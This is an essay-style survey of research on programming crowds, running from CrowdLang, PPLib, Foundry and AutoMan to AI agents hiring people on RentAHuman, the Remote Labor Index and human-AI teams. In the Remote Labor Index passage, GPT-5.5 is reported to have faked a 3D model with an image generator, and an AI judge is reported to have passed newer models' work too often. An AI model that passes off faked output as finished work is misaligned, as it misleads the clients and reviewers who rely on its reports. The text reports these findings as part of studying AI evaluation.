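The Zurich group also planned to build the social operating system that the article called for. The project's University of Zurich web page, *CrowdLang and CrowdOS*, describes CrowdOS as software that would assign people to tasks and handle contracts and payments, and CrowdRecombinator as a tool for designing new processes. The Swiss National Science Foundation began supporting the project in October 2012. Minder, Bernstein and two colleagues had presented one part, CrowdManager, in June 2012. It dealt with how to allocate tasks to workers and what to pay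 them when the work has a deadline.

CrowdLang led to a company, Kunendo, which Minder started with Damian Schärli, another former Zurich student. Feichter (2015) explained its method in *Accessing the global brain*, an article in a University of Zurich magazine. Software split a book into sentences and translated them, selected workers corrected the results, other workers voted on the best version, and the program put the text back together. Software and people then checked the grammar and the flow from one sentence to the next, which handling sentences separately would otherwise miss.

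In a pilot project, the system translated a John Grisham novel in about four hours for less than $70. Bernstein told Feichter that professional translators had confirmed it "fulfilled 90% of a traditional translation". That figure is a professional's overall opinion, unlike the 75% from the experiment, which is a count of matching words. According to the article, the novel was translated from English into German, the reverse of the 2012 test. Bernstein's research group had already written on its blog in December 2011 that specialists considered its translations by monolingual workers 90% of the way to professional quality. Nobody explained whether the missing 10% was a minor fault, such as stiff dialogue, or a serious one, such as getting the murderer's identity wrong.

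If the novel had 100,000 words and its sentences averaged 15 words, it had nearly 6,700 sentences, and the $70 price comes to about one cent for each. That cent had to cover the correction, the votes and the later checks, so either most sentences received very little human attention or the workers earned very little.

Kunendo hoped to have 1,000 freelancers and at least ten clients by the middle of 2016. It is unclear what became of the company, which does not appear in the University of Zurich's *Spin-off and other companies*, the informatics department's list of firms founded by its students and researchers. The list does include TextShuttle, a machine-translation company from another group. Machine translation is now far better than the software that CrowdLang improved on, and University of Zurich (2025) reported that AI was taking over more and more of the work. By then, Supertext, a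 Zurich language services company that had merged with TextShuttle, was combining machine translation with professional proofreading.

### PPLib: letting the program run the trials

CrowdLang made it easy to change a design, but a person still had to decide which designs to try. In 2016 Patrick de Boer and Bernstein published PPLib, which automated much of that work. The programmer describes the problem as a few abstract steps, such as producing alternatives and deciding among them. PPLib has a collection of known ways to do each step and generates the possible combinations. It then runs them with real workers and compares the results. The project's public code page, University of Zurich's *PPLib People Programming LIBrary*, describes how to ask workers simple questions, build processes out of those questions, and run the "Recombinator".

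The name refers directly to the Process Recombinator of 1999, which produced many designs. A firm could hardly have tried each of them. With paid micro-tasks, a programmer can actually run dozens of designs, because each trial costs little and affects nobody's career.

Find-Fix-Verify was a strong rival to PPLib for shortening text. It came from Soylent, a word processor that uses crowd workers to edit text, which Michael Bernstein (a different Bernstein) and colleagues built in 2010 using TurKit. First, several workers mark passages that could be shorter. Other workers rewrite only the passages that enough of the first group marked. A third group votes to remove rewrites that are clumsy or change the meaning. Dividing the work this way guards against workers who delete a single word just to get paid and overeager workers who rewrite everything.

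PPLib generated 41 candidate processes for this task, including variants of Find-Fix-Verify. Find-Fix-Verify itself did well, but five of the others repeatedly produced better results. The repetition matters because crowds vary from one run to the next. If all the candidates had been equally good, roughly half would still have beaten any given rival in a single trial by luck.

De Boer and Bernstein also used PPLib for translation, where several of its processes came close to an expert's work. The processes ranked differently than they had for shortening text, so a design that did well at translating might do less well at shortening, even though both jobs consist of rewriting text and choosing the best version. De Boer and Bernstein concluded that no single formula fits all problems, so a programmer needs to recombine and test processes for each new problem.

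This is a mixed result for Bernstein, Klein and Malone, who had hoped to get beyond trial and error. PPLib makes trial and error faster and more orderly, but offers no theory that would let a programmer skip it. It also needs a way to score the results and enough similar work to justify the trials. Running each of 41 candidates ten times means 410 paid runs, which makes sense for a publisher with thousands of pages to shorten but not for someone with one long letter. De Boer and Bernstein therefore worked on making the search cheaper in *Efficiently Identifying a Well-Performing Crowd Process for a Given Problem* (2017).

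All four systems belong mainly to one of the article's six metaphors, the intellectual supply chain, with contests and votes at some of the links. Workers receive a piece of text, work on it and pass it on, almost never speaking to each other. CrowdForge gave workers the most freedom, since whoever wrote the outline decided what the later tasks would be, but even there nobody could send the outline back. The systems' main tests used text that a stranger can judge in a minute or two. None of them was used to settle a dispute about a crowd's goals, as a city would have to do before removing parking spaces.

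## Reception, objections and the arrival of capable AI

Ross Dawson, who had written a book on networks and was working on crowdsourcing, responded to the new paper in *6 mechanisms that will help create the global brain*. He counted the MIT center's work among the best in the field and reprinted all six of the paper's metaphors, but he did not think "programming" was the best metaphor. He preferred to think about the structures and mechanisms from which collective intelligence would emerge, though he granted that programming could be a useful frame.

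Dawson gave no argument for this. Bernstein, Klein and Malone counted setting rules and rewards as programming, so the disagreement is partly about what the word means. The rest is about how much control a designer should expect. Someone who thinks of contest rules as a program may be slow to notice that the entrants have their own aims.

The computer scientists Giunchiglia and Robertson had already met this difficulty in *The Social Computer* (2010), which proposed combining people and machines to solve large social problems. They wrote that people "cannot be programmed", but that incentives or laws can induce them to behave in certain ways. Their main example is an imaginary flood in Trentino, an Italian region of about 600,000 people. Phones tell residents where the water is heading and where to find boats. A program sends a doctor to an injured person, finds in a hospital database that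 the doctor has the wrong training, and sends the missing knowledge to the doctor's phone. Most residents are looking after themselves and know nothing of the overall plan.

This social computer is smaller than the global brain because it has a boundary, but it includes more kinds of things. Giunchiglia and Robertson count roads, buildings, laws and customs as parts of it and regard this infrastructure as its operating system. Bernstein and colleagues looked mainly to contracts, payments and markets. Trentino's version has an advantage in a flood because a government can close roads, which an online market can't do. It also needs more justification, since residents can't opt out of a law the way they can ignore a two-cent task. Giunchiglia and Robertson therefore called for democratic control that protects individuals and minorities.

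### Work that outgrows its plan

A more serious objection to programming crowds came from researchers who had built such systems, including Michael Bernstein of Stanford, who had led the work on Soylent. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) studied 22 workers in six online teams, each with a workflow to follow on a complex web-development project. Using activity logs, chat messages, survey answers and the work itself, they found that the workflows helped people coordinate but often kept the teams from changing their plans as the work went on.

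Retelny and colleagues suspected that workflows have a fundamental limit, because they fix the plan beforehand and complex work requires people to revise it in ways that nobody can foresee. Six teams working on websites cannot show that this limit always holds, but the reasoning applies well beyond that kind of work. *Crowdsourcing Team Formation With Worker-Centered Modeling* raises the related concern that software choosing workers' teammates for them can tire them and make them collaborate less well.

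The Stanford group had run into the problem itself. *Flash Organizations* (2017) reports that Valentine, Retelny and colleagues first gave expert freelancers a fixed sequence of tasks, but the teams kept failing at open-ended goals. The paper presents an alternative, a web platform called Foundry that arranges freelancers into roles, teams and a hierarchy, like a film crew. People who have never met can work together because each knows what a designer or a tester is supposed to do.

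Foundry lets members edit the organization chart the way programmers edit shared code. Any member can copy the current structure, change the copy (by adding a task or a role, for example) and submit the changes to the person one level up. If that person accepts them, the software merges them into the official version and recruits any new workers needed. It emails freelancers who have passed a test in the relevant skill, and the first to respond has ten minutes to accept the job.

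Three leaders from outside the research team each had six weeks to complete a project. One, a medical student, wanted an app that would let ambulance crews report injuries before reaching the hospital. Another project produced a storytelling card game, and the third produced a website where the consulting firm Accenture could plan workshops. Together the leaders employed 93 freelancers, who completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours. Hiring took 14 minutes on average. The projects cost $89,445, or about $27 per hour of work, compared with a few cents per task on Mechanical Turk.

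The plans changed constantly. The medical student needed an expert on American health-privacy law and, finding none on the market, hired a security engineer in Cairo to learn it. The makers of the card game hired 12 poets, found that their poems did not sound alike, and hired another to unify them. CrowdForge had no comparable way to add an editor once the work was under way. At Accenture, the leader disliked one designer's drawings but valued his leadership, and so put him in charge of the team and gave the drawing to others.

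Valentine and colleagues counted 566 changes to the three organizations. Team leads proposed 68% of them. The counts for the separate projects imply that the overall leaders proposed another 22% and ordinary workers 9%, although the paper's summary reverses those two figures. The crowd therefore reshaped the plan mostly through the team leads, who were its middle managers. Some workers would have preferred more careful planning and fewer changes.

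All three leaders were satisfied, and outside experts judged the products acceptable. Valentine and colleagues claimed only that such organizations can do complex work. They did not claim that these organizations do it better than an ordinary firm or a team with a fixed workflow, and they ran no comparison. The researchers also helped the leaders use the software but made none of the decisions.

This criticism applies most strongly to the intellectual supply chain, a metaphor that fits only when a programmer can specify the tasks and the flow of information in advance. The criticism therefore also limits what one can conclude from TurKit, CrowdForge, CrowdLang and PPLib. It does not apply to idea ecologies and games, whose designers never prescribe the steps, or to deliberation, in which people can raise a new issue at any time. It does apply to a web of dependencies, unless the participants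 can redraw the boundaries between their parts.

Flash organizations come closest to the article's radically fluid virtual organization. In the article, however, the programmer chooses among organizations that offer to do a job, whereas Foundry's leaders built their own, one role at a time. Flash organizations also relied on hierarchy, although Bernstein, Klein and Malone had hoped to replace command-and-control. A traditional chain of command was a convenient way to let strangers change a plan without undoing each other's changes.

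### Hiring people through software

Software could take over more of the manager's job for small questions with definite answers. Barowy, Curtsinger and colleagues (2012) built AutoMan, a system in which the programmer writes a question and sets a budget and a confidence level, such as 95%. AutoMan then determines how many people on Mechanical Turk to ask, how much to pay them and how long to give them.

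It decides how many to ask by working out how easily people who answer at random would agree. If *n* people choose blindly among *k* options, the probability that they all choose the same one is

*k* × (1/*k*)ⁿ.

With a yes-or-no question, five people would agree by chance 6.25% of the time and six people 3.1% of the time, so AutoMan starts with six. With five options, three people are enough, because they would agree by chance 4% of the time. Two people who type the same seven-digit number have almost certainly read it. When people disagree, AutoMan calculates how many more answers it needs and buys them.

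AutoMan raises the pay for a task whenever nobody takes it. If pay rose too fast, workers would do better to wait. If a task has a 50% chance of still being available in the next round and its reward doubles from six cents to 12, a worker who waits earns six cents on average, the same as for taking it now. The reward can therefore grow by a factor of up to 1/*p* per round without making it worthwhile to wait, where *p* is the probability that the task remains available. AutoMan estimates *p* from how often workers have left its tasks unanswered.

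In one test, AutoMan had people read the number plates in 72 very difficult photographs, twice. It got 91.6% right, at about 12 cents each. Programmers can also set a value for their own time. Raising that value to $50 cut the time for another job from between one and three hours to under three minutes, because the system asked more people at once.

AutoMan's confidence level measures how unlikely the workers' agreement would be if they were clicking at random, not the probability that the answer is right. If six workers all mistake a husky for a wolf, AutoMan will return "wolf" with 95% confidence. Barowy and colleagues state that they assume workers answer independently and do no worse than guess.

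A question about how many spoiled apples were in a picture exposed another limit. People disagreed about what "spoiled" meant and split almost evenly between two answers, so AutoMan kept buying answers until one was far enough ahead. Barowy and colleagues considered this correct behaviour, but the problem was the ambiguous question, which a human manager would probably have rewritten after reading a few replies. AutoMan also withholds pay for answers it classes as incorrect, so someone with a sensible but unpopular idea of a spoiled apple could have gone unpaid.

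AutoMan provided scheduling, pricing and error control, which were part of the social operating system that Bernstein and colleagues wanted. It was not designed to learn what each person was good at, and money was the only incentive it offered.

RentAHuman, a market for hiring people, opened on 1 February 2026. Its customers include a new kind of employer, AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks. An agent can search a directory of people by location and hourly rate, message one of them or advertise a job (Becher, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, 2026). The site holds the payment until the worker sends proof, usually a photograph. The jobs are mainly things that software cannot do, such as collecting a parcel or attending an event.

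By 11 March the market had nearly 600,000 registered workers but only about 11,300 advertised jobs. A co-founder said more than 5,500 jobs had been completed. Becher also described a *Wired* journalist who cut his rate to $5 an hour and still heard nothing from the agents.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined all 303 advertisements publicly visible on 20 February. These offered 12,049 places, because one advertisement may seek hundreds of people. The paper gives two different totals for filled places, both under 3% of those offered. About a third of the advertisements (99) came through a software connection, and the rest through the ordinary website. People can use the software connection too, so a person may have posted some of the 99.

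Mehta and Deshkumar also found advertisements seeking help with fraud and impersonation, most of which simple filters would have caught. Workers had little way of knowing whom they were dealing with, because the site labelled the advertiser as human in 300 of 303 cases, including all 99 that came through software. One of the researchers applied for a job that required following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent proof. The advertiser never accepted the application, and so got the work for free.

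RentAHuman looks more like a social operating system than AutoMan does, because any program can use it to find and pay people for many kinds of work. But "Programming the Global Brain" also called for reliable contracts and good matching. RentAHuman was weak at both, and its directory of 600,000 people is of little use to those listed if hardly anyone is hiring.

### AI in the crowd's place

"Programming the Global Brain" left creativity and high-level thinking to people. AI models now do some of that work, and the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of it they can do to a professional standard. The index contains 240 projects, including animations, architectural plans and product designs. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, which was formed by the merger of oDesk and Elance, the 2012 article's examples of fluid organization. Half of the projects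 had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and half had cost more than $200.

An AI agent receives the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Human judges compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Within eight months, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

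In just over a year, AI went from failing nearly all of these jobs to completing about two in five. A programmer who would once have hired a freelancer can often try a model first. But the index leaves out projects that require dealing with other people, so it can't show whether AI could replace a flash organization or settle an argument about parking. Models also still fall short in some ordinary jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

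Techniques for programming crowds have proved useful for programming large language models, the kind of AI that produces text. Like crowd workers, these models can make mistakes on a long job, and developers often divide such a job into a chain of smaller requests. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 107 papers on crowd workflows and these chains, and rebuilt three crowd workflows with a model in place of the workers. One was Soylent's method of shortening text. Another wrote short stories, which human raters preferred to those the model wrote from a single request.

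The workflows needed changes, though. Different people asked to continue a story will naturally take it in different directions, but the model's answers were less varied, so the designers had to build variety into the process. They also found that a model was limited as a checker of its own work. A crowd workflow partly avoids this problem because the person who votes on a sentence is usually not the person who wrote it.

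Using several different models may not solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the most accurate models tended to share errors even when different companies had built them.

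Language models do work that once required people, but their errors still tend to repeat, as Bernstein, Klein and Malone had observed of ordinary software. This weakens the case for having them do the same task several times, even though that is cheaper than paying several people.

Checking the work has the same difficulty. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for older models matched that of human judges. It passed newer models far too often. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% accepted by people, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D but used an image generator to fake a picture of it. To catch this, a judge had to open the 3D model file and inspect it, which requires the computer skills that the agents lacked.

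Criticism from AI still improved the results when the Center had a second agent review each draft and send it back for revision. The AI judge also ranked the models in nearly the right order, but human judges had to decide whether the work was good enough to sell.

### Are people and AI better together?

Malone returned to the division of labour between people and computers in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments, giving 370 separate comparisons. Each experiment had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The researchers compared the combination with whichever of the two did better alone, which is a harder test than comparing it with people alone.

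On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. They did better than people alone, but in many cases the AI would have done better without them. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The people evidently overruled the AI too often when it was right. With photographs of birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. Across the experiments, combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that people who know the subject are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

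Combinations showed a loss in performance on decisions, such as diagnosing a disease or choosing a forecast. They did significantly better on creating things, such as text or images, but only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creation.

These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before AI agents could complete a freelancer's project, and AI has since improved relative to people on many tasks. If the pattern holds, a person who reviews every decision of a stronger model will more often make the result worse. But in nearly all of the experiments, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final choice. A program could instead give each step to the person or the AI, whichever does it better, as Bernstein, Klein and Malone had in mind. The experiments provide little evidence of how well that works.
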